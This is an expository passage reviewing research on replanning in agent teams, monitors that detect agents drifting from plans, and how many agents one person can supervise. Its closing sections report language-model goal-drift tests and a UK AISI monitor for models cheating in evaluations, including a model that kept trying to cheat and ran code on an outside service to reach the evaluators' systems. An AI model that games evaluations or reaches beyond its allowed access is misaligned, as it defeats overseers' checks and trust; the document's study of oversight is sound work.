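A team could stop all work after a serious change and make a new joint plan. This prevents agents from adjusting to plans that are about to change. But if 50 agents stop for ten minutes, the team loses 500 agent-minutes, whereas five agents replanning for ten minutes use only 50. Some agents, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop at all. A central planner may also be too slow. Maheswaran and Szekely point out that as a team grows, collecting everyone's information can take longer than the agents have to decide.

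Contingency plans let agents do some of their planning before anything fails. If agent B in the example from Goldman and colleagues plans for both outcomes of A1, it only needs to learn whether A1 succeeded, and does not have to replan if it failed. Other agents that know about both branches can prepare for them too. A supervisor can also approve the branches in advance, which is not possible with a plan that agents improvise under pressure. But the number of branches grows quickly, since ten steps that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and the plans will still miss many surprises.

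Agents can also limit their coordination to an abstract level. Clement's *Abstract Reasoning for Multiagent Coordination and Planning* represents each agent's work as a hierarchy of tasks that break down into individual actions, so agents can reason about their own and each other's tasks at several levels of detail. Suppose two delivery agents need the same narrow bridge. They could agree that one will use it in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Each can then rearrange its stops without telling the other, provided it crosses the bridge in its own half of the day. This loses some efficiency, since the bridge may be empty for most of the morning while the second agent waits.

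This arrangement makes clear to a supervisor which changes agents may make privately and which they must discuss. But the agreement has to cover every detail that matters to the supervisor. If a delivery must stay refrigerated, an agreement that covers only the bridge would let the agent switch to a vehicle without cooling.

When an agent has to change its plan, it can often repair the old plan instead of making a new one. This usually saves effort and keeps more of its promises to other agents, although some failures leave very little of the old plan usable. Doyle and Wellman (1990), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, propose that an agent should revise part of a plan only if it expects this to be better than using that part unchanged, after allowing for the work of finding what needs revision and revising it.

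The outcome of such a rule depends on whose costs the agent counts. Suppose a revision would gain an agent 15 units and take 5 units of effort, and every other agent that has to replan loses 10. With k = 4 and p = 0.2, an agent that counts only its own effort calculates a net gain of 10. If it also counts the expected cost to the agents it affects directly, 4 × 0.2 × 10 = 8, the gain falls to 2. But the whole cascade changes four other plans on average, at a cost of 40, so the team loses 30. At p = 0.1, the cascade would cost the other agents only about 7 in total, and the same revision would be worthwhile. An agent would therefore need some idea of how far its changes usually spread, which it cannot learn from its immediate neighbors alone.

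### The Coordinators simulations

The largest simulated comparison of replanning methods came from Coordinators, a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The program aimed to develop software that would help military units in the field adapt their plans as conditions changed. Three research teams built competing systems, and DARPA had the systems independently evaluated on simulated missions, separately from the program's field exercises.

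The missions used a version of the TÆMS language. Every agent received an initial schedule from a central program but saw only the part of the task description connected with its own work. It could carry out only one method at a time and attempt each method only once. It learned how long a method took and how well it turned out only when the method ended. New tasks could arrive and deadlines could move during the mission. *Predictability & Criticality Metrics for Coordination in Complex Environments* (Maheswaran, Szekely and colleagues, 2008) describes this kind of environment as dynamic, uncertain and nonlinear, the last because a single missing part can reduce the value of a whole group's work to nothing.

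The three systems handled changes differently:

- The flexible-times system gave each method a range of acceptable starting times instead of a single time. A method that could start anywhere between times 10 and 14 had 4 units of slack. The system looked for a new plan when events forced a method outside its range, and agents could then explore joint changes.
- The Markov system had each agent work out in advance what to do in many of the situations it might reach, much like a large set of contingency plans. Agents also negotiated commitments, which made some actions more attractive to them.
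- The criticality-sensitive system, built by Maheswaran and Szekely's team, let agents make only small changes, but they considered these changes very often.

The last system's agents could remove a method that no longer helped, add one while they were idle, or replace one with a similar method. An added method had a lower priority than the original schedule, so the agent would abandon it when a more important method was due to start. A replacement could not be much less likely to succeed than the original, and it could not do more harm to other tasks. These limits made one agent's change less likely to upset another's plan.

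To choose between changes, the agents passed each other numbers rating each task's importance to the mission. One of these is the "backbone value", an estimate of the probability that the whole mission will fail if a given task fails. In the system-evaluation example, the mission needs the experiments, and either A or B can run them. Running the experiments has a value of 1, split equally between A's method and B's, so each has a value of 0.5. When A's experiments fail, the value of B's method rises to 1. This tells B that its method has become critical, even if it can't see the part of the plan that explains why.

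Another number, the "backbreaker value", is the estimated probability that the mission will fail if a task succeeds. For example, doing the analysis prevented C from attending the morning meeting. If the team had no other time to meet, C's success at the analysis would have made the mission fail.

Each agent recalculated these numbers from those of neighboring tasks and passed on the results. News of one event could therefore spread through the whole task description while most agents did not change their plans.

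An independent group created 448 test scenarios with 25 to 100 agents and between 848 and 13,662 tasks and methods. Simulated time advanced in one-second steps, and most methods took between 3 and 14 of these steps. The evaluators gave the best result on each scenario a score of 100 and scaled the others to match. Maheswaran and Szekely report these averages:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
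| Criticality-sensitive | 98 |
| Flexible times | 80 |
| Markov | 56 |
| Initial schedule, never changed | 38 |

The criticality-sensitive system got the highest score in 436 of the 448 scenarios. The unchanged schedule scored so low that a supervisor who forbade all changes to prevent plan drift would have lost well over half of the achievable result.

A very simple strategy also did surprisingly well. It kept the initial schedule and had idle agents add methods at random, at a lower priority than the scheduled ones. The flexible-times and Markov systems mostly failed to beat it. Maheswaran and Szekely conclude that the random additions helped because they were frequent and unlikely to damage the rest of the plan.

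Maheswaran and Szekely give several reasons for the weaker results of the other two systems. Both judged changes mainly from each agent's partial view of the mission, and neither looked for changes very often. The flexible-times system also reasoned with expected outcomes. If a method was equally likely to take 1 unit or 11, for example, the system would treat it as taking 6, though it never took exactly 6. Both systems also allowed larger changes, whose effects on the rest of the team were harder to judge. They argue that agents should make only changes whose effects they have enough information to predict.

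This explanation is plausible, but the tests do not isolate it. The systems differed in how they represented plans, what information they shared and which changes they allowed, so any of these could account for part of the gap. The explanation also comes from the winning team. The Markov system did well on scenarios that its own designers submitted. Those scenarios were small enough for it to consider every possibility, and they confined the uncertain outcomes to single agents.

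The evaluators scored only mission quality, so the results do not show how many plans each disturbance changed or whether the agents stayed close to what someone had intended. The criticality-sensitive agents scored 97 without an initial schedule, almost as well as they did with one. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a team followed the plan it was given.

### Which changes should reach the supervisor

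None of these simulations had a human supervisor, so they offer only indirect evidence about what one should be told. In the Coordinators scenarios, several methods could finish each second, too many for a person to follow. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, so reporting only large changes would be easier to manage but could miss important ones. An agent might postpone a task by two hours without affecting anything, while another might break one of the supervisor's limits by switching data sources, which takes a second.

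The criticality numbers could be a better test. When A's experiments failed, the backbone value of B's method reached 1, meaning the team had no other way to do the experiments. A supervisor might want to know this before B ran into trouble, while there was still time to find another machine. But like GPGP's quality figures, these numbers don't reflect limits missing from the task description.

Warnings about likely failures also involve a tradeoff between warning early and avoiding false alarms, which Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992) studied through experiments and a model in *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*. Suppose an agent has four hours to check 60 reports and can check at most 20 an hour. If it has checked only 18 after two hours, it will certainly miss the deadline, because it would need to check 21 an hour. A monitor that waits until this point will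 raise no false alarm, but the supervisor can save the plan only by adding help or changing the deadline. If the monitor instead warns after one hour because the agent has checked only 8 reports, the warning may be a false alarm, since the agent could still finish by checking about 17 an hour.

False alarms become a greater burden as the team grows. If 5 of 100 agents will fail and an early warning rule flags those 5 and 20 others, four out of five warnings will be false. The supervisor could accept that proportion for steps that are hard to undo and use a rule that warns later for the rest.

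A supervisor could also receive one report for each cascade instead of a notice for each change. If every notice named the event that started the cascade, a program could combine the notices that named the same event. For the system evaluation, it might report that A's hardware failed, that C took over the analysis, and that the meeting moved to 4 p.m. This would show the supervisor the combined effect, which is easy to miss in separate notices. The program could wait for the cascade to settle before reporting routine changes, but it would have to report immediately if an agent was about to do something irreversible.

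The supervisor's corrections can start cascades too. In the simple model with k = 4 and p = 0.2, an instruction that changes ten agents' plans would lead to about 50 changed plans, if the ten cascades did not overlap. A supervisor with several corrections may therefore do better to send them together, so that agents do not rearrange their work for the first and then again for the next.

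## Experiments on detecting agents that have left the plan

In the earlier simulations, agents sent notices and warnings when they knew their plans had changed. An agent whose sensor has failed, or that has misread its task, may not know it has left the plan and so will send no notice. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers tested four ways for a monitor to find such agents. The monitor can collect regular reports from every agent, check each agent's progress against what the plan requires, infer the agents' plans from their routine messages, or check whether teammates are still following the same plan. Nearly all the monitors were programs, though one experiment also used people. No experiment tested whether a person could use a monitor's findings to bring a team back to the plan.

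### Collecting reports

Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, estimated what regular reports would cost for a team of 11 agents that simulated the evacuation of civilians from a threatened area. Eight of the agents flew helicopters. The others planned routes, looked up threats and took instructions from a human commander. A 15-minute run would involve roughly these numbers of messages:

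| What the agents send | Messages |
|---|---|
| Reports of their state at short, regular intervals | 50,000 |
| A report each time they start or end a plan | 2,000 |
| Only their normal messages to each other | 100 |

Regular reports would come to about 56 messages a second, or nearly twice that with 20 agents. The normal traffic was light because the agents used STEAM, which leaves out messages that are unlikely to be worth sending.

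Reports would also have required changes to agents that several laboratories had already deployed, and these changes could have disrupted the agents' timing. But the team was hard to follow without a monitor. In trial runs, operators in different states sometimes had to phone each other to find out whether the system was working.

Even regular reports can fail to reveal an error. A pilot that has missed a waypoint would truthfully report that it is still flying toward that waypoint. To find the error, the monitor would have to compare this report with those of the pilot's teammates or with the intended plan.

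### Checking progress against an envelope

Cohen and colleagues studied a check that uses fewer resources in Phoenix, a planner that fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park by sending bulldozers to build firelines. Phoenix gave each plan a slack-time envelope, a limit on how far the plan may fall behind at each moment. The envelope allows an initial period without progress, then requires steady progress until the deadline.

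Suppose a vehicle has to drive 10 km in 10 minutes, with 2 minutes of slack. After minute 2, the most distance it can have left and still be on schedule falls by 1.25 km a minute, reaching 5 km at minute 6. If it has 6 km left at minute 6, the monitor warns that the plan is likely to fail.

To test such warnings, the researchers simulated 1,139 trips between points 70 km apart. With a deadline of 15,000 seconds, 654 trips succeeded and 485 failed. A monitor that warned after 5,000 seconds about every vehicle with at least 60 km left would have caught 261 of the failures (54%) and given false warnings about 37 of the successes (6%). About seven in eight warnings would have been right. If failures were as rare as in the earlier example of 100 agents, most of the rule's warnings would be false.

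A short delay can sharply reduce the chance of finishing on time. In a simple model, a vehicle has to cover 25 units in 50 steps and has an even chance of moving one unit at each step. If it has 15 units left after 25 steps, its chance of arriving on time is about 21%. After five more steps without progress, the chance falls to 2%. Cohen and colleagues found that a straight-line boundary came close to the best possible rule throughout a trip if it included the right amount of slack.

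A supervisor could use an envelope without knowing how an agent makes its decisions, because an envelope needs only a measure of progress. But it cannot reveal a departure from the plan that doesn't affect that measure. For example, an envelope based on distance flown would not reveal that a helicopter had flown past its waypoint.

### The pilot that missed the waypoint

*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a failure in a simulated mission. Three helicopter pilots had to fly to a waypoint, where a scout would continue toward the enemy while two attackers landed and waited for its signal. One attacker's sensor failed, so it did not detect the waypoint and flew on behind the scout. The other attacker landed. The team was now in disagreement, meaning its members were carrying out different team plans while each believed the others were following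 the same one.

Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failure reports from their helicopter and soccer teams. In a preliminary count, at least 30% of the failures involved a breakdown in the relationships between agents. The agents did not detect any of the reported breakdowns, though human observers usually noticed them quickly. Constant communication was again impractical, partly because the radio had failed in some cases.

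The researchers instead used plan recognition, which infers an agent's plan from its behavior. The monitor has a library of the team's plans, arranged as a tree with the whole mission at the top, team plans below it and individual actions at the bottom. It then works in four steps:

1. It marks every plan that could explain what each agent is doing. A landed attacker may be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. A scout flying ahead may be scouting, as it should while the attackers wait, or may still be flying the original route.
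2. It combines these possibilities into an explanation of what the whole team is doing.
3. It compares the agents' plans from the top of the tree down. All three pilots are carrying out the mission, but at the next level one attacker is flying the route and the other is waiting. Since these are team plans, the difference is a disagreement. Differences between individual actions within the same team plan are allowed.
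4. It looks for a difference in beliefs that would explain the disagreement. The landed attacker must believe that it has reached the waypoint, or it would not have started waiting. The flying attacker cannot believe this, or it would have stopped flying the route.

The flying attacker can do all of this itself. When it sees that its teammate has landed, it can infer that they have reached the waypoint and land too, without first finding out that its own sensor has failed.

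A monitor can detect a disagreement even if it misunderstands the cause. In another mission, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it, but in one version of the test neither attacker received the message. The scout saw them on the ground and guessed that headquarters had ordered them to halt, when they were actually waiting for its signal. It was still right that the team disagreed, because neither halting nor waiting fitted the plan to join the scout. But a supervisor who acted on the wrong diagnosis might have looked for an order that nobody had sent.

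### False alarms and missed failures

In the earlier paper *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, Kaminka and Tambe define two properties of a detection method. A method is sound if it never raises a false alarm, and complete if it never misses a failure. A failure here is a disagreement about the team plan.

A monitor often has several possible explanations for what it sees, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Kaminka and Tambe rank explanations by coherence, which is the number of agents divided by the number of different plans they are following. For three agents, an explanation with one shared plan has a coherence of 3, and an explanation with two plans has a coherence of 1.5.

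If the monitor always chooses the most coherent explanation, its detection is sound, meaning it raises no false alarms. When the agents agree, the correct explanation has the highest coherence, so the monitor raises no alarm. But it may miss a disagreement when the agents' behavior also fits a shared plan. If the monitor always chooses the least coherent explanation, its detection is complete, meaning it catches every disagreement, but it may raise an alarm about a team that is working properly. Both guarantees require each agent's true plan to be among the possibilities the monitor considers.

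Kaminka and Tambe tested these rules on all eight combinations of pilots that could miss the waypoint. Six of them cause a disagreement. In the other two, the pilots either all detect the waypoint or all miss it.

| Monitor and rule | Disagreements found, out of 6 | False alarms, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, most coherent explanation | 4 | 0 |
| Attacker, least coherent explanation | 6 | 2 |
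| Scout, most coherent explanation | 6 | 0 |

The scout happened to have a good view of the difference, but a single monitor may not. Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule based only on coherence can be both sound and complete for every team. For example, to an attacker still flying the route, a scout flying ahead looks the same whether it is also flying the route or has started scouting. A fixed rule treats both cases the same, so it will either raise a false alarm in the first or miss the disagreement in the second.

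The monitor can reduce the problem by using both rules. A disagreement is real if it appears even in the most coherent explanation, and the team agrees if even the least coherent explanation contains no disagreement. The monitor needs to ask the agents only when the two rules give different answers. In the waypoint test, an attacker using both rules would have to ask in four of the eight cases, while one using only the least coherent explanation would have to check an alarm in all eight.

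### Sharing the monitoring among the agents

A team can get both guarantees without these questions if its members monitor each other and their behavior differs enough from plan to plan. The helicopter team has four plans:

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Fly | Fly |
| Wait at the waypoint | Land | Fly |
| Halt on orders | Land | Land |
| Join the scout | Fly | Land |

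Any two rows differ in at least one column. An agent whose behavior differs visibly between two plans is a key agent for that pair. The attackers are key agents for the pair of plans "fly the route" and "wait at the waypoint", so the scout could always tell these two plans apart by watching the attackers.

Kaminka and Tambe proved that detection is sound and complete if every pair of plans has a key agent, every member watches the key agents, and each member chooses the most coherent explanation of what it sees. Suppose some agents are flying the route and others are waiting. If an attacker is flying, the waiting agents can see that its behavior does not fit their plan, and if it has landed, the flying agents can see the same, so at least one member will notice. The proof assumes that all members share every team plan, so it does not apply directly to teams that split into subteams with different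 plans.

An alarm shows that agents disagree, but not which one has left the intended plan. If both attackers miss the waypoint, they fly on together while the scout correctly starts scouting. If the pilots settled the disagreement by majority vote, the scout would have to abandon the plan, even though it is the only one following it. The supervisor, or a program that has the intended plan, has to decide who is right.

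Watching every key agent is difficult in a large team. Kaminka (2008), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, showed that the other agents need to watch only one key agent for each pair of plans they might confuse, as long as all the key agents for that pair watch each other. Simulated soccer players could usually see only two or three key agents, and their views met this condition in only about 5% of the thousands of game situations reconstructed. A looser condition, which Kaminka believed might be enough but did not prove sufficient, would hold in more than 70% of them.

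When an agent's behavior doesn't show which plan it is following, the agent can become a key agent by broadcasting its current plan. A designer could therefore require reports only at those points.

A supervisor could also use the agents' logs to compare their plans after a run. Kaminka and Tambe did this for two versions of a soccer team by measuring how long its players took to agree again after one of them changed the team plan. In games of 6,000 time steps, the defenders of the 1997 version took 57.5 steps on average without communication and 6.8 with it. The defenders of the 1998 version, whose players were better at observing the field, took 13.0 steps without communication and 4.0 with it. These measurements could help a supervisor decide where extra messages are worthwhile, though they come too late to correct the run.

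### Inferring plans from routine messages

A monitor cannot watch the movements of agents that are spread across the country, but it may be able to read the messages they already send each other. Kaminka and colleagues built a program called Overseer to do this for the evacuation team. The agents sent only about one message for every 20 changes in their individual states, so Overseer had to work out most of the changes from indirect evidence:

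- **Messages.** A message that announces the start or end of a plan shows what the sender is doing. Some doubt may remain, because the helicopters land once to pick people up and again to drop them off.
- **Time.** Overseer estimates the chance that a step has ended within time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where 1/λ is the step's average length. For a step that lasts a minute on average, this chance is 63% after one minute and 86% after two.
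- **Agreement.** If one transport helicopter starts a team plan, Overseer assumes that the rest of its subteam has started it too.
- **Silence.** Overseer learned from an earlier run which changes of plan the agents usually announce. If they have not announced such a change, it has probably not happened.

Silence can be strong evidence that a team has not moved on to its next plan. Suppose a monitor estimates from the time elapsed that there is a 60% chance the team has moved on, and the team announces such moves 90% of the time. If the monitor has heard nothing, that chance falls to (0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4), or about 13%.

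Kaminka and colleagues tested Overseer on ten runs, comparing its best estimate of the team's state with the true state 22 to 45 times per run. When it tracked each agent separately, using only that agent's messages and the time elapsed, its estimates were correct less than 4% of the time. With all four kinds of evidence, its average accuracy was 84%, ranging from 72% to 97%. When the researchers repeated three of the runs with 10% of the messages hidden from Overseer, its accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points in two of them and by slightly more than 10 in the third.

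The researchers then gave five novices and one expert the same task on those three runs. The participants read the messages in printed booklets, along with the plan library and the average length of each step. They had no time limit but could not look ahead or change earlier answers. The novices averaged about 60% and stayed below 70% even on their best run. Overseer did better than the expert on two runs, but the expert did much better on the third.

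The expert was Kaminka, who had helped build Overseer and already knew the test runs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other experts would do. It does suggest that a person without special training would struggle to follow even 11 agents from their messages. A supervisor watching a live team would also have much less time.

The results also do not show how well Overseer detects plan drift. Most of its accuracy came from assuming that teammates agree and that they announce changes as usual. An agent that has silently left the plan breaks both assumptions, so Overseer may wrongly treat its silence as a sign that nothing has changed. Two test runs with relatively many crashed or unresponsive agents give some evidence of this weakness. The predictions about messages were less useful in those runs because Overseer had learned them from successful runs.

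### Monitoring thousands of agents

The number of possible explanations grows quickly with the size of a team. If each of ten agents could be following any of four plans, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but the whole team agrees in only four of them. Kaminka's YOYO algorithm therefore uses a single plan tree for the whole team and stores only explanations in which the agents agree. If the observations fit none of them, the agents must disagree.

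Kaminka and Bowling's *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* gives an example from simulated soccer. The players have one team plan for normal play and another for interruptions, when they must return to set positions and stand still. A player that does not hear the referee's signal will keep playing. If one player is standing in position while another runs toward the goal, YOYO marks both team plans as fitting some observations and contradicting others, and reports a disagreement. It does not report one when forwards attack while defenders defend, because the tree records which plans belong to which subteam.

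Kaminka compared YOYO with an older method that keeps a separate plan tree for each agent. The tests used randomly generated problems based on the plans of the helicopter and soccer teams, with 2 to 3,000 agents. With the largest teams, the older method took hundreds of seconds to check for a disagreement, while YOYO took less than one second. The older method was almost as fast when each action could belong to only one plan, so most of YOYO's advantage came from handling ambiguous behavior.

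YOYO's detection is sound, but a single monitor working alone can still miss disagreements. YOYO also cannot directly identify which agents disagree, so the supervisor of a 3,000-agent team would need another program to find them. Its speed depends on a plan library that is manageable in size and does not change while the agents work.

### Teams that leave the plan together

None of the agreement checks would detect the failure if all three pilots missed the waypoint, because the pilots would still agree as they flew on toward the enemy. Kaminka and Tambe describe another case in which the scout keeps searching for an enemy it never finds while the attackers wait indefinitely, so the team never finishes its mission even though its members agree completely.

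Kaminka and Tambe intended agreement checks to complement checks on whether the agents are achieving their goals. An envelope could warn that the attackers had waited too long. To detect the missed waypoint, the monitor would need to compare the helicopters' positions with the waypoint's location, which has to come from the intended plan. Only the supervisor should be able to change the monitor's copy of that plan, because if the copy changed to match what the agents did, the monitor would miss their departures from the original plan.

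Agents can also share a team plan and still carry it out badly. In another mission, one pilot failed to process its instructions correctly and hovered over the base while the others left. All of them had selected the same team plan, so the agreement check found nothing wrong. The pilot detected its mistake by comparing its actions with those of a teammate in the same role. However, this comparison can raise false alarms, because teammates sometimes have good reasons to act differently. A designer therefore has to decide for each task how much difference is acceptable.

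Agents sometimes break the plan by choosing the same action. In some missions, only one helicopter at a time was supposed to attack by rising from behind cover to fire, so two pilots that chose to do this together were breaking the plan. A monitor therefore has to distinguish actions that agents should take together from those they should take in turn.

All of these methods rely on knowledge of the plans the agents might follow. The proofs of soundness and completeness assume that the monitor always considers the true plan, so they don't apply when an agent invents a plan outside the library. The monitor may then match the agent's actions to a familiar plan and find nothing wrong. Overseer also assumes that the agents' messages are truthful. That was reasonable for the evacuation team, because the agents were writing to their own teammates and the same operator ran both the team and the monitor.

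### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers now measure a similar problem in agents that run on large language models. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which an agent trades stocks. The experimenters divide the stocks into two groups, one that serves the agent's assigned goal and one that serves a competing goal. The agent can then drift in two ways:

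- **Through action.** It buys stocks that serve the competing goal, or saves its money when it should be investing in stocks that serve the assigned goal.
- **Through inaction.** In some tests, the agent first works toward a temporary goal and then has to return to its original one. It drifts if it fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

Suppose an agent returns to its original goal and makes ten correct purchases, but its $100,000 portfolio still includes $80,000 of stocks from the temporary phase. A monitor that checked only new purchases would find no drift, even though most of the money would still be invested for the wrong goal. Overseer would have the same difficulty, because an agent that fails to do something may send no message to overhear. To detect the drift, the monitor would have to compare the whole portfolio with what the supervisor intended it to contain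 by then.

The experimenters can measure this drift because they decide in advance which stocks serve which goal. A supervisor would need similar definitions for real work, where one action may serve several goals. The tests also follow individual agents, so they do not show whether teammates would correct an agent's drift or copy it.

The tradeoff between false alarms and missed failures also remains. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to detect models that cheat in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, the institute treats the monitor's counts as minimums. A supervisor should likewise treat a low count from such a monitor as a minimum.

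In one of these evaluations, a configuration error had made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked no information. Crossing a boundary triggered the alert, so detection did not depend on a plan library or an honest report from the model. A supervisor could use such alerts to protect the most important limits in an intended plan, though they would not detect drift within those limits.

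Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how people might lose the ability to audit AI systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterward. It draws on 25 expert interviews, so it is better evidence of what specialists expect than of how often monitors fail. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* links the problem to longer and more autonomous tasks, which give an agent more time to drift from the plan before anyone examines its work.

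## Experiments on how many agents one person can supervise

A monitor can show that an agent has left the plan, but the supervisor still has to work out what went wrong and correct it. This takes time, which limits how many agents one person can supervise. In the early 2000s, robot-control researchers began to measure that limit. Unlike most of the earlier research, their experiments put people in charge of the agents.

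### Estimating the limit

The usual estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to bring it back up to standard. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive the limit for agents that are all alike and do not depend on each other. While one of n agents works unattended, the supervisor has to attend to the other n − 1, so (n − 1) × IT must fit into NT. This gives

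n ≤ NT/IT + 1.

Fan-out is the largest number of agents one person can supervise. If agents can work for 20 minutes unattended and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can attend to ten other agents while the first one works, so the fan-out is 11. In a mixed team, the agent that needs the most frequent attention sets the limit. If one agent could work unattended for only 6 minutes, a supervisor who visited every agent in turn could manage only three others.

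A supervisor with 11 agents would always be busy, since 11 interventions of 2 minutes fill the 22-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the supervisor to seven agents. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

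### Experiments with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could probably handle and counting how many were active on average. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each guiding up to 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how well they dealt with obstacles:

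| Type of robot | Fan-out with many obstacles | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same person could therefore manage one or two robots of one type and nine of another. Fan-out for the path-planning robots also fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when the maze no longer fitted on the screen and participants had to scroll. Because a fan-out figure depends on the person, agent, task and display, a supervisor cannot assume that it applies to other work.

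Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a person, by placing robots in random positions and timing how long they made progress. The results were much too high. In the races, people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set short goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out formulas both overestimated how many robots a person could manage. The less accurately people judged the robots' ability, the further the actual number fell below what that ability would allow. In the earlier example, a supervisor who checked each agent every 8 minutes instead of every 20 could manage only five. One who waited 40 minutes could in theory manage 21, but each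 agent might spend half of that time doing unacceptable work.

### Waiting for attention

The basic formula also assumes that the supervisor notices every problem immediately and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell tested what happens when this assumption fails. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defenses. They completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

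The researchers measured three kinds of delay. Dealing with an aircraft's problem took 82 seconds on average, and waiting while the operator dealt with another aircraft took 35 seconds. The longest delay, at 264 seconds, came when an aircraft needed attention and the operator did not realize it. This kind of delay made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

If WT is the time an agent waits before the supervisor begins to help, the estimate becomes

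NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

Including these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The smallest reduction came from the version that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version pointed out upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the experiment cannot rank the displays reliably. But it shows that a helpful warning can draw attention away from something more urgent.

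Operators also need time to regain context. Crandall and colleagues found that a robot's performance could keep falling after the operator returned to it, until the operator understood its situation. If regaining context adds a minute to each 2-minute intervention in the earlier example, the estimate falls from 11 agents to seven. If each agent also waits 2 minutes for attention, it falls to five.

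### When agents depend on each other

If agents are independent, doubling their number doubles the supervisor's work. If they depend on each other, the supervisor may also have to deal with the connections between them, and the number of possible connections, n(n − 1)/2 for n agents, grows faster than the number of agents. For example, if each agent needs 2 minutes of attention an hour and each pair needs another 30 seconds, 10 agents take 42.5 minutes an hour, but 20 take 135 minutes, which is more than one person can give. Real teams seldom have a connection between every pair, so the supervisor's load usually grows more slowly.

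Connections between agents also make interventions longer. If each intervention in the earlier example took another 3 minutes because the supervisor had to check the agents that use the result, the estimate would fall from five agents to three.

But some connections between agents' work make supervision easier. Crandall and colleagues measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used them to predict how well one person could manage three robots, and tested the predictions with 24 others. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with less capable robots, participants finished much sooner than predicted. Because any robot could collect any target, participants stationed robots in different areas and waited for targets to appear nearby. A supervisor may be able to manage more agents if the agents can take over each other's work.

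### Commanding a plan

A supervisor can also save time by giving instructions to a group. Christopher Miller and colleagues modeled their Playbook approach on the way sports teams use plays. The operator calls a plan that the agents already know and adjusts it, for example by choosing which agents take part or which areas to avoid. The agents then work out the remaining details. If one 2-minute instruction could direct five agents, the basic formula would allow 11 groups, or 55 agents. However, one misunderstood instruction could then misdirect five agents.

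Experiments with single robots show why longer instructions help. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots in three ways: with a joystick, with an instruction for the next intersection, or with a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds without attention, robots given a series of points were still working at about 40% of their capacity, while the others were making little or no progress. When eight people used a real robot, a series of points again let them neglect it for longer, but single-intersection instructions produced better performance while they were attending to it. The real robot could not always determine its exact position, so it sometimes misplaced the points on its route.

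*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which people needed to command whole groups of agents to manage large teams, but doing so also made them less able to observe and direct individual agents. A supervisor who approves a shared plan therefore still needs a way to examine one agent's work.

An operator who commands a whole group must also decide when to intervene. Robot swarms, which are large groups that coordinate through simple local rules, need time to settle after a command. Operators sometimes get better results by leaving the swarm alone until it has settled, which researchers call "neglect benevolence." For example, suppose ten robots are still gathering and pass on commands only to neighbors within 10 meters. If only six are close enough to receive a new command, those six leave and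 the swarm splits. If the operator had waited another half a minute, all ten might have received it.

A supervisor who sees agents setting off a chain of replanning in one another may do better to wait, since a correction could set off more replanning. This is an inference from swarms, and it would not apply if an agent was about to do something irreversible.

### Applying the robot results to knowledge work

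The causes of delay found in the robot experiments should also affect people who supervise agents doing writing, research or programming. These supervisors can overlook an agent that needs help, and they need time to remember what each agent was doing. The experiments are a poor guide to how many agents one person can supervise, partly because the tasks were short and many participants were students with little practice.

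A more basic difference is that a robot's failures are often easy to see. Olsen and Wood could tell that a robot had stopped making progress because it had stopped moving. A language-model agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing plausible work, so the supervisor may not know when the agent's neglect time has ended. Reviewing the work then becomes part of interaction time and may take longer than giving the next instruction.

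In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to do six short programming tasks, each with the help of one coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed the error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

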